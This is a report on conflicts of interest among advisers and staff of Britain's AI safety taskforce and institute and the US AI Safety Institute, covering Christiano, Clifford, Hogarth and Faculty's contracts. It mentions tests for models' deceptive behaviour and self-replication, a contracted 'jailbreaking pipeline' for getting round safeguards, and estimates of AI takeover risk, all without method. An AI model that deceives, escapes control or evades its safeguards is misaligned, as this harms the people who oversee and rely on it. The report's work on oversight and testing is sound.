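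A second progress report, also called *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), followed on 30 October. By then the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. ARC Evals, a team within ARC, tested models for dangerous autonomous abilities, and Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project was to design tests for harms to society. The others were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, OpenMined, RAND and Redwood Research. Neither report gives the value of any contract or makes clear which partners the taskforce paid.

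Some organisations appear more than once in these lists. The taskforce partnered with Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, where some of its researchers had worked. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the taskforce on secondment. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had previously run a safety evaluation at OpenAI. The department was responsible for deciding whether someone who had recently left Redwood could work on the taskforce's partnership with it.

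Faculty is a special case because Hogarth owned shares in it when he became chair. He may have sold them because of the partnership, even though DSIT considered the company out of scope. If he still owned the shares when the partnership began, his promise to stay out of procurement decisions would have applied.

### The criticism in Politico and Byline Times

Politico published *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* on 14 September 2023, a week after the first progress report. The article set out concerns about ARC and about Sunak being influenced by "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. The Lords committee cited it in *Large language models and generative AI* for the complaint that these fears distract from more immediate problems such as copyright infringement, bias and unreliable models.

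The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, made a more detailed case in October. It wrote a briefing on four members of the taskforce and published a shorter version as Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The briefing called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". It reported these ties:

| Member | Tie to a technology company | Tie to effective altruism |
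|---|---|---|
| Clifford | Two founders of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First | None reported |
| Bengio | Google had given Mila about $10 million since 2016 | Mila had a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy |
| Krueger | None reported | About $2.3 million in grants from linked funders |
| Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 | Had advised Open Philanthropy, and ARC had linked funders |

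Open Philanthropy was the largest funder linked to the movement. The Citizens took much of this information from public documents such as grant pages and company announcements, and the government does not seem to have disputed any of it. The dispute is over what these ties imply.

The most striking figure for an individual is the $2.3 million that Krueger "personally received", according to the Byline Times article. The briefing lists five grants but does not say who controlled the money. Grants to an academic usually pay for students, staff and computing, so the money was probably not personal income. The grants still matter because a laboratory that depends on a funder may hesitate to contradict it. But Krueger's role was to help plan research over a couple of months, so the briefing exaggerates when it calls him "core" to the taskforce.

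The case against Bengio is weaker. Google's gifts went to a large institute over several years. The Citizens also noted that the software company ServiceNow had bought a start-up he co-founded, kept him on as a research adviser and sold services to the British government. It asked whether these ties had influenced his selection, but offered no evidence that they had. His scientific reputation, which the briefing itself called unparalleled, is enough to explain why he was chosen.

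The Citizens also argued more broadly that the companies gained from talk of distant catastrophe, because it drew attention away from the harm they were already doing and could justify rules that kept out competitors. Some companies may well have reasoned this way, but the theory is a poor test of any one adviser's independence because it fits almost any advice. An adviser could be accused of serving Google either by opposing regulation, which would save the company money, or by supporting strict regulation, which would protect it from smaller rivals. Bengio had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have held back Google along with everyone else. It would be more informative to compare each adviser's recommendations with the companies' requests, but DSIT does not appear to have published the board's advice.

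The claim that the taskforce ignored present harms was only partly right. Its name and most of its partners suggested a focus on future dangers, but the Collective Intelligence Project joined at the start to work on social effects. By the end of October the taskforce had also brought in Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in those effects who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter. Harm to society was one of the four topics it prepared to demonstrate at the summit.

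The Citizens' strongest questions were factual. It asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and what the department's conflicts policy meant in practice for people other than Hogarth. DSIT did not respond to either question. The first progress report had stated only that all appointments would comply with the normal policy, without describing its requirements. DSIT could have settled the first question with a short reply that revealed nothing about Christiano's other finances.

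### An adviser whose own organisation was a partner

ARC Evals tested whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, and had done so for OpenAI and Anthropic before they released their systems. The taskforce planned to work closely with ARC Evals in the weeks before the summit, so Christiano was advising a public body that had chosen part of his own organisation as a partner.

This is an ordinary conflict of interest, regardless of Christiano's views. A partner can gain money, access to models or prestige, and an adviser might influence whether the work continues or how seriously officials take the results. But the decisions that affect the partner are few and easy to identify, so officials can list them in advance, ask the adviser to leave the room for each, and keep minutes that an auditor can check. In the United States, section 208 would probably bar a government employee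 in Christiano's position from those decisions without a waiver.

A shared outlook is much harder to manage. Suppose an adviser believes, as his funders do, that losing control of AI is the greatest danger it poses. That belief may influence all his advice on which tests to run first, so recusing himself from a single meeting would not solve the problem. He may have held the belief long before he met the funders, who perhaps supported him because of it, and it may be true. A government that excluded people for holding it would be judging them by their opinions, and would lose people who had thought hard about the subject. It can more usefully appoint others who disagree with him, and have them argue the point in front of whoever makes the decision.

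The Citizens combined its criticism of effective altruism with its concern about how DSIT had handled the partnership with ARC. The second concern was stronger and did not depend on the first, but combining them made it easier to dismiss. The department does not appear to have said whether Christiano had any part in choosing ARC Evals. There was an obvious innocent reason for the choice, as very few groups had tested unreleased models for these abilities. ARC Evals also separated from ARC by the end of 2023 and became an independent organisation called METR, which loosened the connection.

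### Why the government wanted them

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join two months earlier. The taskforce measured its progress by adding up the years its researchers had spent on such work:

| Date | Combined experience in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years (one researcher) |
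| September 2023 | More than 50 years |
| October 2023 | 150 years |
| April 2024 | 168 years (30 technical experts) |

If the last total belongs to those 30 people, they averaged between five and six years of experience each. The figures show that the government started with little such experience. They don't separate time at a company from time at a university or non-profit, so they cannot show how many researchers had ties to the firms whose models they would test.

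Testers' inexperience can also benefit the companies. A tester has to know how to draw out a model's abilities, for instance by training it further or giving it the right tools. One who does this badly will underestimate how capable, and so how dangerous, the model is. An institute that refused to hire anyone from industry might avoid financial bias but still produce results that were too reassuring.

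Hiring only academics would have avoided some ties to companies, but not every problem. University researchers had far less computing power than companies did, so fewer of them had worked on the largest models. Gal and Krueger were academics, but Krueger was still criticised because of who funded him. A rule against every connection would also have excluded some of the people who were worried about connections, such as Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, who warned the Lords committee of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

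Pay narrowed the choice further. Hogarth said the taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and wrote that it could compete "on mission" but not on salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged that the approach had worked. They credited the institute with bringing top technical talent into government for less money and finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

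Recruiting through a sense of mission, however, favours people who already think the dangers of advanced AI are serious, because they are the most willing to take a pay cut to study them. The taskforce could therefore have ended up with a fairly uniform outlook without any funder arranging it. Hogarth's own account suggests the circle was close. In the second report he thanked researchers who had urged their contacts to join, and others who had used "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote the taskforce's work. Those contacts helped a new public body find staff, but they were also the kind of closeness that worried the Lords.

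### The warning about capture and groupthink

The Lords committee thought regulatory capture could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. It reasoned that officials who lack technical knowledge may come to rely on a small group of private-sector experts for policy and standards, or that groupthink may allow one viewpoint to dominate without systematic challenge. Either could lead to rules that favour a few companies, for example by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

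Some of those who warned the committee had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and stood to benefit from lighter rules, said that large companies might use speculative claims of risk to build a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made a similar point from a very different political position.

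The peers concluded in February 2024 that the risk of capture was "real and growing", but they did not want the government to stop hiring from industry. They recommended that DSIT and the regulators measure how new policies affect competition, give officials more technical training, and publish proposed standards for consultation. They also suggested "red teaming", in which a group is assigned to attack a proposal before the government adopts it. These measures would apply to the department's policy work, its meetings with industry and its decisions to commission outside advice. When the committee had earlier asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, what his department was doing, he stressed removing barriers for smaller companies but did not propose any stronger safeguards.

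The government's response to Stowell, published on 2 May 2024, covered staff conflicts in two sentences. Everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, which the institute then handled through a process the permanent secretary had agreed. Elsewhere in the response, the government promised to recruit experts from a wider range of backgrounds, which would do more than any declaration to prevent groupthink.

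Stowell's answer, that safeguards had to go beyond declaring interests, makes sense. If, for example, an institute's 30 researchers owned no shares but had all learned to test models at the same three companies, their declarations would be blank, yet they might still use the tests they already knew and miss the dangers their old employers had missed. Stowell therefore returned to the committee's own proposals, asking the government to make competition an explicit aim when it designed and reviewed new policies and standards, and to subject those policies and standards to organised criticism from inside and outside.

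Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that the government had brought in technical expertise "without compromising our impartiality". She presented the researchers' experience at leading AI companies as a strength, and said that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. She had a point about expertise, because a department with its own specialists has less need to rely on what companies tell it. Her argument about regulation was less convincing, because in the same letter she expected the institute to provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach to AI. Its researchers' assumptions could therefore shape regulation even if they never wrote a rule. She did not take up the proposal for organised criticism.

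The institute itself also depends on the companies, a conflict that staff cannot resolve by declaring or selling personal interests. It cannot compel the companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* cited an April 2024 Politico report that the institute had not yet been able to do extensive testing before release, although the companies had agreed to allow it. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. Until Parliament grants those powers, the institute's leaders have a reason to avoid offending the companies, even if nobody on the staff has worked for one.

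### Senior recruits from AI companies

Jade Leung joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023. She had led the company's work on governing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and had worked on safety protocols for its future models. By mid-2024 the institute had also hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked at DeepMind.

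Working at these companies gave them expertise and possibly a lasting loyalty to their former employers. DSIT does not appear to have said whether any of the three recused themselves from testing a former employer's models. None of this is evidence that they favoured those companies.

Leung rose furthest, becoming the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would instead be the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the taskforce Hogarth led in 2023. She would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

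The announcement mentioned neither OpenAI nor any financial interests. Almost three years after she left the company, her old job there is a much weaker reason for concern than it was in 2023. Any shares she still holds would be a stronger one, but the government has not said whether she ever held any. It eventually published a register of interests for Hogarth as chair, and largely the same reasons apply to publishing one for the vice-chair.

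### What is public about the staff

The registers that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began publishing in October 2024 cover members of its boards and committees and people whom ministers appoint directly. Entries can be quite detailed. Clifford's, for example, includes a family member's research post at a non-profit and a past secondment to the department. Although the institute's ordinary researchers run the tests, the registers do not cover them.

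Stowell welcomed the registers in a Lords debate on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that she praised the publication of conflicts for "key senior figures" and warned again about capture. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the index of the inquiry's papers, lists no reply to the letter she had sent Munby three weeks before the debate.

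No figures on the shareholdings or recusals of the institute's other staff appear to have been published, either by the department or in response to a freedom of information request. At least one requester has sought the declarations of Clifford and another appointee, but not those of the researchers. Researchers must declare their conflicts, and a process exists for dealing with them, but outsiders do not know how many researchers have held shares in a company whose model they could be asked to test, how many have had to sell, or how often any have recused themselves.

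The institute has good reasons not to publish a register of every researcher's financial interests. Most researchers are civil servants without public profiles, and the government does not normally disclose such people's finances. Some would probably stay in industry if it did. It would be far less intrusive to publish annual totals, which could show how many staff had declared a stake in an AI developer, how many had sold it, and how many had recused themselves from a test. In 2024, when the institute had 30 technical experts, colleagues might have guessed who was included in a small total. That is less likely now that it has more than 100 technical staff.

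## Paul Christiano's appointment at the US institute

The first dispute at the US institute was over research grants. On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed the executive order on AI that led to the institute, NIST staff told aides of the House Science Committee that it intended to fund two outside groups. NIST had apparently held no competition and published no notice. It then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. A committee spokesperson gave this account to Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023).

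On 14 December six members of the committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They asked for a briefing and urged NIST to award the money transparently, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, one of the signatories. They also doubted the quality of the research NIST was about to fund, writing that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. Good tests could take years to develop, and they did not want NIST to rush.

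The letter did not name the two groups. Politico identified one as RAND, a think tank, citing an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. A footnote in the letter supports this identification because it cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not been peer reviewed. Lucas's spokesperson would not confirm or deny RAND's involvement, and NIST said that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* later said the lawmakers were particularly concerned about a RAND partnership, which goes further than their letter did.

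If the sources were right, there was good reason to ask for a competition. Senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the executive order, so RAND would have received money under a policy it had helped to write, which is a concern regardless of anyone's opinions about AI. Politico's sources also objected to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, had given RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in 2023. It later gave another $2.5 million for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*. The policy professional complained that people worried about existential risk did not meet the standards of measurement science. This may have been true, but the professional worked for a technology company and so was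 hardly neutral about who should test such companies.

NIST does not appear to have said what happened to the two grants. Three months later, the same objections about effective altruism and scientific standards came up again, this time about Paul Christiano.

### Christiano's career

Paul Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The method became a standard part of building chatbots, so critics could not easily call Christiano an outsider to the technical work.

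Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Beth Barnes ran its testing team, ARC Evals, which later became METR. An early METR page lists the team's advisers as Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. Christiano was a board member and technical adviser at METR, but METR's page *Paul Christiano* now lists him as no longer affiliated, without giving a date.

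Christiano also had a connection to Anthropic. In 2023 the company gave a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose some of its directors and eventually a majority. Christiano and RAND's Matheny were two of the first five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described all five as "financially disinterested", so they should have had no stake in the company to sell. According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US institute.

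By then he had also sat on the UK taskforce's advisory board.

### The reported revolt

On 7 March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they expected Christiano to get an important post at the institute. According to the report, they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that NIST had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. The choice reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to VentureBeat's requests for comment when it published the report.

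The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous, and did not say that any of them worked at NIST. Reporters usually describe a source as precisely as the source allows, and citing "a NIST scientist" would have made the story much stronger. That suggests the sources may have been outsiders, perhaps people who had heard complaints from friends at the agency. But they may also have been employees who asked for a vaguer description, since few employees can have known about an appointment that had not been announced.

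The report also gave no number, so its wording could describe two unhappy scientists who talked of leaving or fifty. Later coverage did not settle the matter. A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the episode a "mutiny" but cited VentureBeat as its source. In April, Ars Technica still described the staff opposition as a rumour, in an article that Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted at length. There appears to be no public record of anyone resigning over the appointment. Some people at NIST were probably unhappy, since the reported complaint closely matches the committee's letter, but it is doubtful that many of them ever meant to leave.

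VentureBeat also quoted a defender, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He argued that Biden's order required NIST to work on specific dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano's official biography lists no training in chemistry or biology, so Kaushik probably meant his skill at finding out what a model can do. Kaushik responded to the complaint about the speed of the hire on X, writing that a quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required one.

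He qualified his defence, saying he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since the agency was known for well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He thought the Commerce Department's leaders were responsible for keeping appointments consistent with NIST's methods. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it did drive out the agency's best scientists.

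### The appointment

Raimondo went ahead with the appointment and announced it on 16 April (NIST, 2024). As head of AI safety, Christiano would design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and advise on reducing the risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described his work at OpenAI, ARC and METR in some detail but did not mention the Anthropic trust.

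Christiano was one of five appointees. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, became a senior adviser responsible for contact with civil society. Mark Latonero, who had worked on NIST's framework for managing AI risks, led international work. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had run government research programmes, became chief vision officer, and Mara Campbell, a Commerce Department official, ran operations. So the institute's leaders did not all come from Christiano's circle, though he had the most direct control over the tests.

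Critics tended to run together his former employers, the organisations he had founded and his beliefs about AI. American law treats these very differently:

| Organisation | Christiano's role | End of the role | Rule most likely to apply in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Led alignment research | 2021 | Section 208, if he still had a financial interest |
| Anthropic | Trustee | April 2024 | Impartiality rule, for one year |
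| ARC | Founder and chief executive | Date not published | Impartiality rule, for one year after he left |
| METR | Board member and adviser | Date not published | Impartiality rule, for one year after he left |
| Open Philanthropy | Funder of ARC | Not applicable | None |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Christiano left OpenAI about three years before he joined the institute. The impartiality rule restricts work on a former employer's matters for only one year, so his old job alone gave NIST no legal reason to keep him away from OpenAI's models. But if he still had OpenAI shares, section 208 would have required him to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay out of the tests. It is not publicly known whether he had any. The Citizens asked the British government about this in 2023 but got no answer.

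Christiano's tie to Anthropic was much more recent, and VentureBeat's report did not mention it. He went almost directly from helping to oversee one AI company to testing the industry's models. The impartiality rule covers former trustees as well as former employees. He could argue that he had served the trust, which is legally separate from Anthropic. But the trust's main power was to choose Anthropic's directors, and a reasonable person would probably question whether someone who had just left the trust could judge the company impartially. On that reading, Christiano had to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models until April 2025 unless an ethics official authorised him to take part.

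Anthropic and OpenAI were the two companies that signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and excluding Christiano, its head of AI safety, from half of that work would have hampered it. An official could have authorised his involvement for that reason without telling the public.

The institute dealt with both companies during his first year. In December 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that NIST had worked with both on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, later confirmed that Christiano had worked on evaluating advanced models while in government, but did not say whose. Given his job description, he would normally have taken part in any test the institute ran, but NIST does not appear to have published a record of which tests he worked on.

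### ARC and METR

The worry with METR is favouritism, since an official can help an organisation he founded by hiring it, adopting its methods or paying special attention to its advice. Christiano would have needed authorisation to work on a contract between the institute and METR within a year of leaving METR's board, because the contract would have been a matter with a specific party. If he had still been on the board, section 208 would have treated METR's financial interest as his own.

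METR published comments on a NIST draft about managing the risks of generative AI. There is no evidence that Christiano handled the comments. He could probably have done so lawfully even soon after leaving METR, because the impartiality rule covers only matters with specific parties, and general guidance has none.

This leaves a gap in the rules. Suppose the institute recommended that every developer test whether a model can copy itself and acquire resources, which METR's staff were among the first to do. METR would gain prestige and possibly work, even if the guidance didn't name it. Christiano would gain no money, but he would probably care about the success of an organization he founded. He might also recommend the test because it is a good one, as a head of AI safety with a different background might have done.

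In August 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed Christiano only as its founder, with other people as its directors and officers. By July 2026, Christiano described himself on his website as ARC's executive director and as a technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US institute, where he had previously been technical lead. While he held both roles, section 208 would have barred him from working on any government matter that directly affected ARC's finances. That would have little practical effect unless CAISI paid ARC for research or considered doing so, and there is no public sign that it did.

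### Can a belief be a conflict of interest?

Most of the public criticism concerned Christiano's beliefs. On a podcast in 2023, he estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that ended in human deaths. He put the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level at perhaps 50-50. News reports usually repeated only the higher figure, and The Daily Beast presented it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics considered any such estimate speculative and out of place at a measurement agency.

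The US impartiality rule does not require officials to withdraw from a matter because of their political, religious or moral views, so it fairly clearly does not require Christiano to withdraw over his predictions about AI. A forecast about technology is not quite any of these, but it would be odd to exempt an official's moral belief that future generations matter and not a prediction about what threatens them. The rule also does not cover Open Philanthropy's past grants to ARC.

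The law may be too narrow, however, because selling shares would not correct the bias of a tester who expects catastrophe. Even in good faith, such a tester will look for signs of catastrophe and may read an ambiguous result as a warning. Congress initially gave the institute up to $10 million, too little to test for everything, so time spent on whether a model could escape human control would leave less for fraud or discrimination. Rumman Chowdhury, who by then had also joined the UK taskforce's work on social harms, told Politico that the field contained "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

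Shared funders make this worse by removing people who might object. Open Philanthropy had supported both RAND, which helped with the executive order, and ARC, which had housed the best-known outside tests of AI models' dangerous abilities. The heads of both sat together on Anthropic's trust. If such people agree that takeover is the most urgent risk, officials may count them as independent experts even though they have read the same papers, attended the same meetings and persuaded one another. This was part of the House committee's complaint about "self-referential" findings.

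A rule against strong beliefs about AI risk would be unworkable, because everyone able to run these tests has some opinion about the danger. Worrying about a danger does not make someone unfit to test for it. A scientist who puts the risk of takeover near zero would be no more neutral than Christiano, and might stop testing too early. If a 50% estimate disqualifies a candidate, the government would have to decide whether 10% does, or 1%. Candidates would soon hide their estimates, and the agency would know less about its own staff.

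Beliefs also differ from shares because a shareholder profits when the price rises, whether or not the model is safe, while someone with an honest belief has reason to want the right answer and to respond to evidence. Christiano does revise his estimates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. By November he put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Critics can fairly reply that his estimates are still guesses, even if he revises them.

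The best objection to this defence is that a belief can become an interest when somebody's livelihood depends on it. Christiano had run ARC, which was supported by donors who shared his concerns, and he later returned to run it. If he had announced as head of AI safety that the danger was negligible, ARC would have found it harder to raise money. This gave him an incentive, though a weak one, since he could presumably have earned far more at an AI company. It was also an incentive to be hard on the companies, whereas most conflict-of-interest rules exist because officials might be soft on them.

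On balance, NIST was right not to treat Christiano's belief as disqualifying, but the scientists' reported worry deserved an answer. The House committee had already suggested a good one when it asked for clear metrics, review by outside experts and open competition for grants, which would constrain a tester of any opinion. If a test's instructions are precise enough, someone who expects doom and someone who finds the idea silly should get the same score from it. Their beliefs would still affect which tests they chose, but the executive order helped with this because it had already told the institute to examine weapons risks, whatever Christiano thought about takeover. RAND's role in writing the order weakens this point somewhat, but elected officials had approved the priorities and could change them.

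### What the government disclosed

The Commerce Department's announcement did not mention recusals, waivers or the sale of any holdings. Christiano may have had nothing to sell, and he may have stayed out of every matter involving Anthropic and METR for a year. NIST does not appear to have publicly confirmed either, and American rules did not require it to. No section 208 waiver for Christiano seems to have become public, possibly because he never needed one.

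The contrast with Ian Hogarth is awkward for both governments. Britain eventually published what it had agreed with him, even though its rules were weaker. The United States had criminal penalties, but outsiders could not tell how it had applied the law to Christiano, who ran its tests. It could have answered most of the reasonable questions by adding one sentence to the April announcement that listed the organisations whose business he would avoid and until when. This would have revealed nothing about his finances.

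In September 2026, OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the non-profit, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, and a footnote to the Foundation's announcement said that in that role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations.

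The second part of that recusal is broader than it first looks, and he might need it because section 208 treats an organisation's financial interests as belonging to its directors. The Foundation owns a significant stake in OpenAI. A bad result for a rival's model could benefit OpenAI, so avoiding OpenAI's own tests would not have been enough. Guidance for the few frontier companies could raise the same problem, since it might affect OpenAI's costs without mentioning the company. It is unclear from the footnote whether "OpenAI-related matters" includes such guidance.

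The Foundation also did not say when its discussions with Christiano began. Section 208 applies from the start of negotiations over a position, so he would have had to stay out of matters affecting OpenAI before the public knew that he might join. In his personal statement, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He did not discuss his government role or whether the Foundation would pay him. The recusal covers his future work for the government, but he would still know what he learned about the models of OpenAI's competitors from earlier tests.

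## Matt Clifford, Faculty and Anthropic

Matt Clifford helped design the UK taskforce in 2023 and became vice-chair of its advisory board. He then wrote the government's AI strategy and advised the prime minister on it. Throughout, he chaired a public research agency and part-owned an investment firm with stakes in hundreds of technology companies, so journalists asked whether he could profit from his own advice. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic, and two parliamentary committees asked why the government had agreed that he could keep his post at the agency. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly and no evidence suggests that he did.

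### Clifford's roles

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First in 2011. The firm recruits promising individuals, introduces them to possible co-founders and invests in the companies they start. He stepped down as chief executive in 2023 and remained chair, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) still listed him as chief executive that February. The discrepancy matters because a chief executive would normally have more say than a chair over which companies the firm backs.

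His public posts overlapped with that work and with one another:

| Role | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | July 2022 | Due to end 6 November 2026 |
| Prime minister's representative for the AI safety summit | 1 August 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
| Vice-chair of the UK institute's advisory board | By September 2023 | Not published |
| Lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
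| Prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January 2025 | Summer 2025, by his own account |

ARIA spends public money on high-risk research, much of it related to AI. Clifford writes on his website that he led the design of the taskforce and later took a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First to prepare the summit.

The adviser's post probably gave him the most influence. He was unpaid and reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, a minister told MPs in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). His duties included proposing policies to help the British AI industry grow and dealing with leading AI companies for the government, according to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. He was also to advise on strengthening the country's "sovereign" AI capability, meaning what it can do without relying on foreign suppliers.

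The exact end dates of some of these roles are unclear. DSIT's register gives 12 January 2026 for the adviser's post, presumably the planned end of a one-year term. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed Clifford that month as both the prime minister's adviser and the institute's vice-chair.

### Faculty's work for the institute

Faculty is a London AI company with many government clients. *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'*, an article in Computing, put the company's public-sector contracts at about £45 million over three years. Its head, Marc Warner, had once advised the government on AI, and the company had lent a member of staff to Peter Kyle's office. Clifford owned shares in Faculty, as Ian Hogarth had when he became chair of the taskforce.

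Procurement notices show three Faculty contracts for the taskforce and the institute, worth £1.84 million in total:

| Dates | Value | Work | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research linked to the summit | No competition |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Several topics, including ways round models' safeguards | Direct award |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | Mapping how attackers could defeat closed models' defences | Purchasing system for pre-approved suppliers |

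The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), the official notice of the first contract, justified the lack of competition by claiming that only Faculty could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". It described the work only as linked to "a unique capability" that Faculty had. The end date and the connection with the summit come from BidStats' *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), a copy of another notice. Faculty was therefore working on material for the summit while Clifford led the preparations.

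The second contract was worth more than twice as much as the first. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contracts database, lists its topics as models that handle more than text, a "jailbreaking pipeline", the obfuscation of biological data, and spear-phishing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and spear-phishing is fraud that uses messages tailored to the victim. The notice gives no reason for awarding the contract directly.

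The institute wanted a "significant strategic collaborator" for its safeguards team under the third contract, according to the notice Contracts Finder (2024) published in November. The procedure allows either a small competition or a direct purchase, and the notice does not include which took place.

The claim that nobody else could do the work is plausible for September 2023, when the taskforce had two months to prepare for the summit and few firms had tested advanced models. But the taskforce had ten other partner organisations by the end of October, so the claim was harder to defend by January. Computing reported that some people had questioned the claim.

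Clifford owned Faculty shares when DSIT awarded the third contract on 16 October 2024. The register does not give the date he bought them, so it is unclear whether he owned them during the first two. There is no evidence that he took part in choosing Faculty. The contracts were small compared with Faculty's other government work and can't have added much to the value of his stake. Still, the institute's chair had promised to stay out of procurement decisions involving his own investments, and the public had no way of knowing whether its vice-chair had done the same.

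### The information request

On 12 September 2024, DSIT received a freedom of information request about Clifford and Saul Klein, another Faculty shareholder with a post connected to the department. DSIT had said that both men had declared all relevant conflicts to the permanent secretary. The requester asked for the declarations, the related correspondence, and the number of conflicts DSIT had identified in Clifford's work on the Action Plan.

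The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied on 10 October and published a register of Clifford's interests the same day. This let it formally refuse to send the requester the declaration, since the law exempts information that a requester can find elsewhere. DSIT's *Response* (2024) acknowledged a "wider public interest" in the declaration. DSIT withheld the value of Clifford's shareholdings as personal data. Klein's interests were already in the department's annual report.

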